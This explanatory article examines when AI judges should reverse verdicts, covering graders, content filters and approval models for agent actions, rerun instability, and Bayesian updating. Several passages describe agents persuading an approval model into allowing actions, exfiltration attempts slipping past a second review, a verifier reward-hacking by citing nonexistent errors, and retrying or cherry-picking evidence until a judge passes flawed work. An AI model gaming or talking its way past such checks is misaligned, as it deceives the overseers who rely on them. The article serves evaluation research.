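# When an AI judge should reverse its own earlier verdict

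## What AI judges decide and how their verdicts are reopened

An AI judge is an AI model that grades, compares, approves or blocks output from another model or from itself. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", after the large language models (LLMs) behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge receives the output, normally with the task that prompted it and a rubric of written criteria. It returns a verdict, which a person or a program records and acts on.

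*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes AI judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes one or more candidate outputs C and returns a result R. The survey traces the appeal of AI judges to the weakness of older automatic measures, which counted the words an output shared with a reference text and so did badly on open-ended writing. An AI judge handles such writing better and costs far less than a human reader. Because it is cheap, anyone can also ask for a second verdict, which may differ from the first, and someone must then decide which should stand.

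### Where the verdicts go

Many benchmark scores now depend on AI judges. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a model-based grader, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The grader decides whether a response meets each criterion in its rubric. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria in total, and a response's score is the points it earned divided by the points it could have earned. MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics, adopted AI judges later. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they used to compare final answers with a symbolic parser, a program that checks whether two formulas are equivalent. As the problems got harder, the parser became brittle and needed more manual repair, and they replaced it with an AI judge in August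 2026.

In training, the verdict becomes a reward, the number that a learning algorithm tries to increase. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to score proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1, then used its scores to reward a model that was learning to write proofs. Their company, DeepSeek, went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) by having the model in training also serve as the judge, guided by rubrics, on tasks that no simple test can check. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model under five different judges and found that changing the judge alone produced a substantial spread of scores. A wrong verdict is hard to take back in training, because reversing it later does not undo the learning step that used it.

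Content filters use judges to sort messages into safe and unsafe. Li and colleagues describe building a judge either by giving a general model the policy in its instructions or by training a smaller model on examples of safe and unsafe text.

The newest large use of AI judges is approving the actions of AI agents. A coding agent usually works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs permission to reach outside it, which used to come from the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, where a separate reviewing agent now grants or refuses this permission to the coding agent Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer saw the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped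 and asked the user after the other three.

In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar check the default for new sessions on several plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. In a trial, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

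### Labels, scores and choices

A verdict is a label, a score or a choice. A label puts the output in a category, such as "criterion not met", "unsafe" or "deny". A score places it on a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning first and the number last. For a choice, the guide's other template shows the judge responses A and B to the same question and asks which is better.

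The form of an AI judge's verdict tends to depend on what the verdict is used for. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that choices between two outputs are central to collecting preferences for training, while marking a student's solution calls for a score, which depends heavily on missing steps and partial credit.

The form of the verdict also affects what counts as a reversal, meaning a change to the opposite verdict or to a materially different one. Reversals are fairly clear when the verdict is a label or a choice, but a score needs a threshold. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta of how AI judges behave under pressure, sets the threshold at two points on a five-point scale, so a move from 4 to 2 counts and a move from 4 to 3 does not. That is sensible for filtering out drift, but it can miss a change from pass to fail, such as a move from 4 to 3 when the pass mark is 4.

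### A disputed proof

Suppose a task asks for a proof that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. A model answers that n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers, and that 6 divides this product because at least one of the three is even and one is a multiple of 3. An AI judge grades the solution with a rubric that accepts it only if every step follows. The judge marks it wrong, saying it ignores the possibility that the even number and the multiple of 3 are the same number. The model correctly objects that any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6, whichever factors supply the 2 and the 3, so the verdict was a mistake.

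A slightly harder task is to prove that 24 divides n³ − n for every odd n. The model writes that n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so 4 divides the product, and that 6 divides it by the earlier argument, so 24 does too. The grader marks this wrong as well, and the model again objects, this time that any number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. That is false, since 12 is divisible by both but not by 24. The statement about odd n is true, but this argument does not prove it, so the verdict was right. Both objections are short, confident and worded almost identically, so the grader can tell them apart only by checking the arithmetic.

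Both situations have counterparts in practice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that gave near-zero marks to fully correct proofs because the model writing them had made a false start. In one case, DeepSeek's R1 wrote incorrect equations for an olympiad problem, then restarted and reached a valid solution. Human graders mark the final argument, so an objection on that ground would have been right. However, Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. A model that does this will object to verdicts whether or not they are correct.

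Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could earn full reward in training by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while citing errors that did not exist, so they trained a second checker to catch this. A verdict may therefore be correct even when a model has correctly refuted the reason given for it.

### What reopens a verdict

Reconsideration is any step that decides an existing verdict again. The simplest kind is a rerun, which puts the same question to the judge with nothing added. A grader that reads the same proof again may return a different mark. Developers use reruns to test how stable a verdict is. In their most intensive searches, Shao and colleagues ran 64 verifications on each candidate proof and kept refining until a proof passed all 64 or the search reached its limit. When the judge chooses between two outputs, a variant of the rerun swaps their order. Li and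 colleagues report that the usual practice is to record a tie if the swap changes the winner.

A challenge is a message that disputes a verdict after it has been given, with or without reasons. It can come from the model that was marked or from a user. Under OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, a user can pick a recently denied action and approve it for one retry. The reviewer then sees the user's approval as context but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. *Jagged Judges* expects something similar in content moderation, where the affected party, or an AI model acting for it, would supply a counterargument, though it also says that most judges today give one verdict and probably never receive a reply. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic deliberately keeps the agent from arguing with the model that approves its actions.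 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the approving model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, because a persuasive agent might otherwise talk it into approval.

Evidence from outside the exchange, such as a test run, a counterexample, or an independent expert's reading, can also reopen a verdict. The number 12 would be enough to reopen the verdict on the second proof above. Outside evidence can also be wrong. A human annotator who checked 100 of MathArena's AI verdicts on another task disagreed with five of them. On further review, Dekoninck and colleagues attributed three of the five disagreements to annotator error.

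A change in the standard behind a verdict can reopen it even when nobody disputes the verdict itself. An answer key may turn out to be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 version of this hard mathematics benchmark corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 12 more. This immediately reopened any mark based on the old version of those problems. A rubric may also change. One MathArena test asks models to prove a false claim and awards 3 points for saying outright that the claim is false. A model that openly altered the claim and proved the altered version would earn 2. The MathArena team noticed that some of these altered claims still contradicted the paper that had refuted the original, and capped such answers at 1. A judge that had already given such an answer 2 points had applied the earlier criteria correctly.

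A different judge can also reopen a case. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three models label each case independently, and any case on which they disagree goes to a fourth, GPT-6 Astra. MathArena ran its new judge over the answers to every earlier edition of its final-answer benchmark and found that it agreed with the established label on 99.65% of them. A judge that decides again without seeing the earlier verdict or the conversation around it is a fresh judge. Unlike the original judge, it has no earlier position to defend or abandon.

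Real cases mix these routes. An objection may carry new evidence, and a new judge often arrives with a new rubric. Even an objection that adds nothing new makes the judge answer the question again, so some reversals that follow a challenge would have happened if the judge had simply been asked again.

### Four outcomes

However a verdict comes to be reopened, it was either right or wrong to begin with, and the judge either keeps it or reverses it. In the disputed proofs the four combinations look like this:

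| | Judge keeps the verdict | Judge reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **First verdict right** (the proof for 24 is flawed) | Right verdict kept: the grader still rejects the proof | Corrupting reversal: the grader gives in and accepts a flawed proof |
| **First verdict wrong** (the proof for 6 is sound) | Wrong verdict kept: the grader still rejects a sound proof | Corrective reversal: the grader accepts the proof |

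*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division for models that answer a science question and then receive criticism. *Jagged Judges* applies the terms "corrective" and "corrupting" to judges. A judge that gives scores can also move from one wrong score to another, say from 0 to 0.5 when the proof deserves 1. The Meta study counts such a move as corrective if it is toward the correct score and large enough.

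For verdicts with two possible values the bookkeeping is exact:

accuracy after = accuracy before + (corrective reversals − corrupting reversals) ÷ number of verdicts

The number of verdicts a judge reverses doesn't show whether the reversals made it more accurate. If a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right and then reverses ten, its accuracy rises to 90% if all ten were wrong, falls to 70% if all ten were right, and stays at 80% if five were wrong. Zero reversals could mean that the judge was right every time or that nothing could persuade it to change a verdict.

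Claude Code's approval check is a measured example of the same thing. A fast filter first decides whether to block an action. If it blocks, the model looks at the same material again, this time with reasoning, and can allow the action. Every reversal therefore goes from "block" to "allow". Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, and wrongful blocks fell from 8.5% to 0.4%. If nearly all of those actions were harmless, about 810 reversals were corrective. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, so 39 reversals were corrupting. Someone reading a log that recorded only "block changed to allow" could not distinguish the corrective reversals from the corrupting ones.

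We can tell how well a judge separates its wrong verdicts from its right ones by comparing how often it reverses each. By Anthropic's figures, the second look separated them well, overturning roughly 95% of the wrongful blocks and 4% of the correct blocks on the synthetic attempts. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the reversal rate for correct blocks was nearer 11%, though that sample is much smaller.

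Final accuracy is a better guide than the number of reversals, but it can hide corruptions (right verdicts made wrong) that are offset by corrections (wrong verdicts made right). Xu and colleagues point out that training on final answers alone can increase both together, and they found that ordinary training on example answers tended to do so. A judge that makes more of both may look steady on average while it gives wrong marks to many people whose work it had marked correctly the first time. In the Meta study, most reversals under pressure were corruptions.

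Sorting reversals into corrective and corrupting requires a known right answer. Some tasks have none, so *Jagged Judges* leaves its political material out of both tallies. Even when there is an answer key, it may be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compared an AI-built answer key, for cases that depend on which regulations apply, with labels that readers had settled by adjudication. The key differed from the labels on 18 of 60 cases, often because it didn't account for a second clause in a newer regulation. If a judge first agreed with the key on one of those cases, then found the clause and changed its verdict, the reversal would be counted as corrupting.

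## How often a verdict changes when nothing else has

Some verdicts that change after a challenge would also have changed if the judge had been rerun without one. The rate of change on reruns is therefore the baseline for measuring a challenge's effect. *Jagged Judges* puts this rate at 2–9%, but studies designed to measure changes on reruns often find higher rates.

### Fifty runs of the same question

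Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put the same comparisons to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times each. There were 29 questions, each with two answers, and on every run the judge had to pick the better answer or declare a tie. The flip rate of a question is the share of runs that departed from the judge's own most common verdict on it:

flip rate = 1 − (runs that gave the most common verdict ÷ all runs)

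The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but few questions were near the mean. The medians were 4% and 6%, while eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. The least stable question, a reasoning task, had a flip rate of 56% with GPT-4.1-mini. The rate can exceed 50% because there are three possible verdicts, and the most common one on that question, a tie, came up in 44% of the runs.

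Yagubyan writes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun, but the per-question figures imply that two runs would disagree about 18% of the time. The one-in-seven figure is the flip rate, which compares each run with the majority of 50 runs. Two single runs disagree more often because either one can differ from the majority. The flip rate also doesn't measure error. If a judge prefers the worse answer in 49 runs out of 50, its flip rate is 2%, and the one run that flipped was right.

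Two features of the design probably raised the figures. Yagubyan chose answers close in quality (the judges' average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10). Yagubyan also shuffled the answers' order between runs, so some flips may come from the order rather than from chance.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When the judges labelled summaries as faithful or unfaithful to an article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most stable of the three, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3%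 of cases. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so two Qwen 3 runs picked at random would disagree at least about 26% of the time.

Reliability coefficients from different test sets are hard to compare because they depend on the answers being graded as well as on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%. The judge's KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as Zhu made the graded answers more varied in quality.

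Newer judges still change their verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models each judge about 500 comparisons three times. Each time, the model judged the answers in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The result was the same all three times in 87% of comparisons for Claude Opus 5.5, 84% for Sonnet 5.5, 94% for Haiku 4.5, 81% for GPT-6 Luna and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

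This variation matters less for a benchmark average than for a single verdict, because random errors partly cancel out when averaged. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

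### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. Each token depends on those before it, so when a judge writes out its reasons, one early draw can lead to a different verdict. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an item's scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

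The same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the output shouldn't vary because the model always takes the most likely token. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature zero, the mean flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but the verdict on one question still flipped half the time.

The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ slightly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the server groups the additions. A judge's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that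 they can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because this variation doesn't come from the random draw.

Operators can remove this variation with software that adds numbers in the same way whatever the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for LMSYS's version of such software. Users of commercial models usually don't have that choice, and some can no longer set the temperature either. Han and Kim could not set it for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

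A perfectly repeatable judge isn't necessarily a better one. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off sampling on the summary task, accuracy fell slightly for all three judges, for example from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen 3. The drops were no larger than the normal variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence that turning off sampling does harm.

Rewording the instructions can also change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that asked for the same decision and ran each one 20 times per question, on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and judge. Some of those changes could be chance, since two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt can have different majorities on a close question. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

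*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined a judge's scores across paraphrased prompts and compared the results with human scores. The match was best when only the items on which more than half of the paraphrases agreed were included. Adding the other items, each with its average score, removed most of the advantage on two of the three datasets. This suggests that a judge tends to disagree with people on the same items where it is sensitive to wording.

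### Stable and still biased

Changing the order of the answers can change a verdict even when rerunning the judge never does. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero, 17 of them with three to five runs per item. Average test-retest reliability was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers.

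Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it was also the most biased by order. It chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. Reruns alone would not have distinguished it from Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, where their reliabilities were 0.98 and 0.97. But Qwen was right only 64.5% of the time on that benchmark, while Claude was right 95.6% of the time and changed only 2% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

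Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed a verdict across Han and Kim's repeats, but its results for the two orders also conflicted, in 14% of comparisons.

### Retrying until the verdict is favourable

Suppose an output deserves to fail, and each independent rerun has a 14% chance of passing it. The chance that five reruns all fail it is 0.86⁵, or 47%, so the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53%

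A developer who can rerun the judge five times and keep the first pass would therefore get this output through more often than not.

53% is too high as an average over many outputs, because some verdicts are much less stable than others. The table compares outputs that each have a 14% chance of passing per run with a mixture in which half never pass and half pass 28% of the time. Both groups average 14% for a single run.

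| Reruns allowed | Every output at 14% | Half at 0%, half at 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 36% | 31% |
| 5 | 53% | 40% |
| 10 | 78% | 48% |

If a single run departs from the usual verdict with probability p, the chance that at least one of five runs does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This function is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly as p grows, so its average over unequal values of p is lower than its value at the average p. Extra reruns don't help outputs that never pass, and an unstable output needs to pass only once, so further passes add nothing. With Yagubyan's per-question flip rates, the five-run chance averages about 36%, but it is 95% for a question with a flip rate of 46%. People who retry until they get the verdict they want will succeed mostly on cases like that.

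Stopping at the first favourable verdict biases the result towards a pass, because every fail leads to another run. Each rerun gives the output another chance to pass, so with enough reruns, any output that has some chance of passing eventually will.

A majority over a fixed number of runs counts every result. In the same example, the bad output would pass at least three of five runs only 2.2% of the time. An output with an 86% chance of passing each run would pass 97.8% of the time, so the rule favours neither passes nor fails. The number of runs must be fixed in advance. If a developer plans three runs and adds two more only when the majority is a fail, the bad output passes 5.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for three fixed runs and 2.2% for five.

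A rule can also be biased toward failure, as when Shao and colleagues look for proofs that pass all 64 verifications. If a verifier wrongly failed a sound proof 5% of the time, independently on each run, that proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. Such a strict rule makes sense when accepting a false proof would be much worse than rejecting a sound one.

### How far a majority helps

Yagubyan estimated how many runs a majority vote needs by drawing smaller samples from the 50 runs. On average, a single run matched the 50-run verdict 86.6% of the time, three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Questions with flip rates under 10% needed three runs to reach 95%, while the others needed 15 to reach 90% and didn't reach 95% even with 50. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

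Majority votes also improve accuracy, usually by a little. On the summary task, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. More than three runs may not help further. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) reports that a majority of three raised a judge's correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and that five or seven rounds did no better overall.

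Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, report a much larger gain from averaging scores. Their judge, GPT-5.4, scored four responses from 1 to 10 and had to give the best one the highest score. Averaging eight runs raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. However, much of the gain probably came from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong choices, because they counted every tie as an error and ties fell from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%.

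Running a judge more times will not correct an error it makes most of the time. If each run has a 60% chance of passing a bad output, a majority vote of five runs passes it 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 passes it 75% of the time. Han and Kim saw a similar limit when they pooled a judge's verdicts over many conversations to decide which of two AI systems was better. With up to 100 verdicts per pair of systems, Opus 5.5 did not reliably reach the human voters' choice on 8 of 23 pairs. The votes record preferences, so Opus's different choices may have been reasonable, but collecting more of its verdicts would not have shown which choice was right.

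### When two runs disagree

Suppose a verdict has two possible values and the judge is right with probability q on each independent run. The chance that the first run is right and the second wrong is q(1 − q), the same as the chance that the first is wrong and the second right. So when two runs disagree, the first is right half the time, whatever q is, even if q varies from case to case. If a judge that is normally right 90% of the time reaches a different verdict on a rerun, that is a good reason to stop trusting the first verdict on that case, but no reason to prefer the second.

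When a judge gives scores, instability is a much weaker sign of error. Lail and Markham tested whether the spread of a smaller model's scores over eight runs could identify its errors. A wrong judgement had a larger spread than a right one only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

How much a matching rerun adds to confidence in a verdict depends on whether the judge repeats its errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time on every case and its errors are pure chance, two matching verdicts are right 94% of the time. If it makes the same errors on every run, the verdict is still only 80% likely to be right after a matching rerun. Reruns can't distinguish between these two judges. That requires testing on cases where the correct verdict is known, or changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers being judged.

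## What Bayesian theory says about changing a verdict

A rerun gives the judge nothing new to consider, whereas an objection, a test result or a second opinion may. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds form:

odds that the verdict is wrong, after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the verdict is wrong than if it is right. A ratio above 1 lowers the probability that the verdict is right, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

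Suppose a grader marks a solution wrong and is 80% sure, so the odds that the solution is correct are 1 to 4. An independent checker then says it is correct. If the checker says this about 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69% that the solution is correct. The grader should reverse its verdict, assuming that wrongly passing a solution and wrongly failing one are equally bad.

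A checker that is right 70% of the time has a ratio of only 7/3. The odds become 7 to 12, so the solution has about a 37% chance of being correct. The grader should keep its verdict but lower its confidence from 80% to 63%. With a checker of this kind, the grader should reverse only if the checker's accuracy is higher than the grader's confidence. When the two are equal, the odds are even, as with two conflicting runs of the same judge.

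If the 90% checker repeats its opinion, the grader should stay at 69%. A checker that has already said "correct" would say it again whether or not the solution was correct, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The ratio depends on how a source behaves both when the solution is correct and when it is flawed, which a single accuracy figure can hide. A checker that approves 90% of correct solutions but also 50% of flawed ones has a ratio of 1.8, so its approval raises the chance that the solution is correct from 20% to 31%. Shao and colleagues found that models tend to call their own flawed proofs correct, so the model that wrote the solution may be an even worse source. If it disputes 95% of the fails it wrongly received and 90% of the fails it deserved, its objection raises the chance only from 20% to 21%.

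The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. A grader that is 99% sure of its verdict would still be 92% sure after the checker that is right 90% of the time disagreed. But if graders that claim 99% confidence are right only 80% of the time, this one should have reversed. An overconfident judge can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly and still keep a wrong verdict.

### Predicting a change of mind

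Before the grader hears from the 90% checker, it can work out how each answer would change its belief that the solution is correct. It expects to hear "correct" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and that answer would raise its belief to 69%. It expects to hear "wrong" with probability 74%, and that answer would lower its belief to 2.7%. The average of the two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 20%, the same as the grader's initial belief.

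This is the martingale property: the expected later belief equals the present belief. It holds for any evidence. If H is the claim and e runs over everything the judge might learn, then

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the possible results will occur, so the probabilities of H occurring with each result add up to P(H).

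A rational judge can sometimes predict the direction of its next change, but the average change it expects must be zero. The grader above can predict that its belief will probably fall, since "wrong" is the likelier answer, but a 26% chance of a large rise balances the 74% chance of a small fall. The property is often summarised as saying that a rational judge can't predict the direction of its next change, which is slightly too strong. It also follows that a judge that rejects whenever it is more than 50% sure can't reject while knowing that every possible result of a check would make it accept. Its later beliefs must average more than 50%, so at least one of them must be above 50%.

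Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that the rule holds because an agent that expected its best guess to rise would already have raised it. Suppose a grader knows that the author of every failed solution will object, and that reading the objections will raise its belief that those solutions are correct from 20% to 40% on average. If 40% of them are correct, the grader's belief should be 40% before it reads the objections. If only 20% are correct, the objections are persuading it that wrong solutions are correct.

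"Expected" here means calculated from the judge's own probabilities. If a judge is 80% sure but right only 60% of the time, good checkers will disagree with it more often than it predicted, and its confidence will fall on average even if it updates correctly. A predictable drift in confidence therefore shows that either the starting belief or the updating is wrong, but not which.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a language model that answers in sequence, using only the initial question and its own earlier answers. The model receives no outside evidence, so its belief should not shift systematically. If the property holds, the belief also converges to a limit, though that limit may be wrong.

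### When an interested party picks the evidence

A developer who wants a verdict reversed will show the judge whatever evidence supports reversal. The judge should therefore compare how likely the developer would be to have favourable evidence if the solution were correct with how likely that would be if it were wrong.

Suppose the developer asks five independent checkers, each 90% accurate, and passes on a single favourable report if any checker gives one. If the solution is correct, a favourable report is almost certain. If the solution is wrong, the chance that at least one checker approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.4 instead of 9, so the solution has a 38% chance of being correct and the verdict stands. With ten checkers, the chance drops to 28%. If the developer had asked five checkers and the judge learned that the other four said "wrong", the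 chance would fall to about 0.03%. Because the same report can justify such different beliefs, a judge needs to know how many checks the developer ran before weighing it.

Silence can be informative too. If the developer could have asked five checkers and has nothing to show, the solution is almost certainly wrong.

Selection matters much less when the judge can verify the evidence itself. The number 12 refutes the argument in the flawed proof for 24, however long someone searched for it and whatever their motive. But this holds only when one fact settles the case. If the judge must weigh two sides, as when deciding which of two essays is better, a party can mislead it by listing real faults on one side and leaving out those on the other.

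### Witnesses who share their errors

If two checkers are each 70% accurate, make independent errors, and both return "correct", their combined likelihood ratio is (7/3)², or about 5.4. That is enough to reverse the grader's verdict, although neither result would be enough alone. If the second checker only copies the first, its agreement adds no evidence.

Most real cases are somewhere between. As a simple model, let the second checker copy the first with probability c and otherwise judge independently with accuracy a. Once the first has said "correct", the second's agreement has a likelihood ratio of

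[c + (1 − c)a] ÷ [c + (1 − c)(1 − a)]

If the second checker copies the first half the time and is otherwise 90% accurate, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7, compared with 9 for an independent checker. The table starts from a 20% chance that the solution is correct and gives the chance after both checkers approve it.

| How often the second copies the first | Two 90% checkers | Two 70% checkers |
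|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 58% |
| Half the time | 80% | 43% |
| Always | 69% | 37% |

The 70% checkers justify reversing the verdict only if they are mostly independent. AI judges built on the same model or trained on similar data may share many errors, so counting how many agree can badly overstate the evidence.

Suppose a checker copies the grader's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently with 90% accuracy. When it disagrees with the grader, it can't have copied, so its disagreement carries the full likelihood ratio of 9. In this model, copying makes agreement weak evidence, and it makes disagreement rarer but no less informative.

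### A new argument about old facts

The objection to the grader's verdict on the proof for 6 stated a consequence of arithmetic the grader already accepted and added no new facts. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner would never have made the mistake and would learn nothing from the objection. A real judge can overlook a consequence of what it knows and then learn a great deal when somebody points it out.

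The statistician I. J. Good allowed for this with "dynamic probabilities", which can change through thinking alone. His example was a chess program, whose estimate of its chances changes as it calculates even though the pieces haven't moved. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a realistic theory must let people be unsure of logical truths they haven't worked out.

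Daniel Garber proposed a more specific repair in 1983. He treated a statement such as "theory T implies fact E" as a separate claim, to which a reasoner may give any probability, so that finding the proof counts as ordinary evidence. Garber was addressing the problem of old evidence, which Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes as the problem of a new explanation of common knowledge. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for the discrepancy. The new derivation gave physicists a reason to believe the theory.

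Garber's approach suits an AI judge because it treats the result of checking an objection as the evidence. The objection's existence is only weak evidence, since anyone can write a confident one. Suppose the grader thinks there is a 20% chance that an objection is valid, and a valid objection would show that the solution is correct. If the grader recognises 95% of valid objections and accepts 15% of invalid ones, an objection that passes its check has a 61% chance of being valid, and the grader should reverse. If the grader accepts half of the invalid ones, the chance rises only to 32%. How much an argument should change a judge's verdict therefore depends on how well the judge rejects bad arguments.

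A judge may also doubt whether it has weighed its evidence properly. Dorst (2021), in *Be modest*, discusses the principle that any investigation that might support a claim might also count against it. Dorst points out that this principle rules out being rationally uncertain about what the rational opinions are. The martingale property implies the principle, so the property can't be a strict requirement for a judge with such doubts.

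### Beliefs that are yes or no

Bayes' rule adjusts a probability, but a recorded verdict often says only "pass" or "fail". The standard theory of all-or-nothing belief is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), who set it out in *On the logic of theory change*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations on a set of beliefs K. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it. Revision by a claim p can be built from the other two, by a formula called the Levi identity:

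revise K by p = (contract K by not-p), then expand by p

For a judge, this splits a reversal into two steps, withdrawing "fail" and accepting "pass", and the judge can stop after the first. Stopping there is the natural response when the odds are even. A system that accepts only "pass" or "fail" then forces the judge to give a verdict that its evidence doesn't support.

AGM also requires changes to be small. When beliefs conflict, the agent gives up the less "entrenched" ones, meaning those less useful for explanation and further inquiry. Suppose a grader believes that the rubric rejects any proof with a gap and that a certain proof has a gap, and an expert then shows that the proof deserves to pass. The grader could give up either belief. Since it relies on the rubric for every other proof, it should normally look for the mistake in its reading of this proof.

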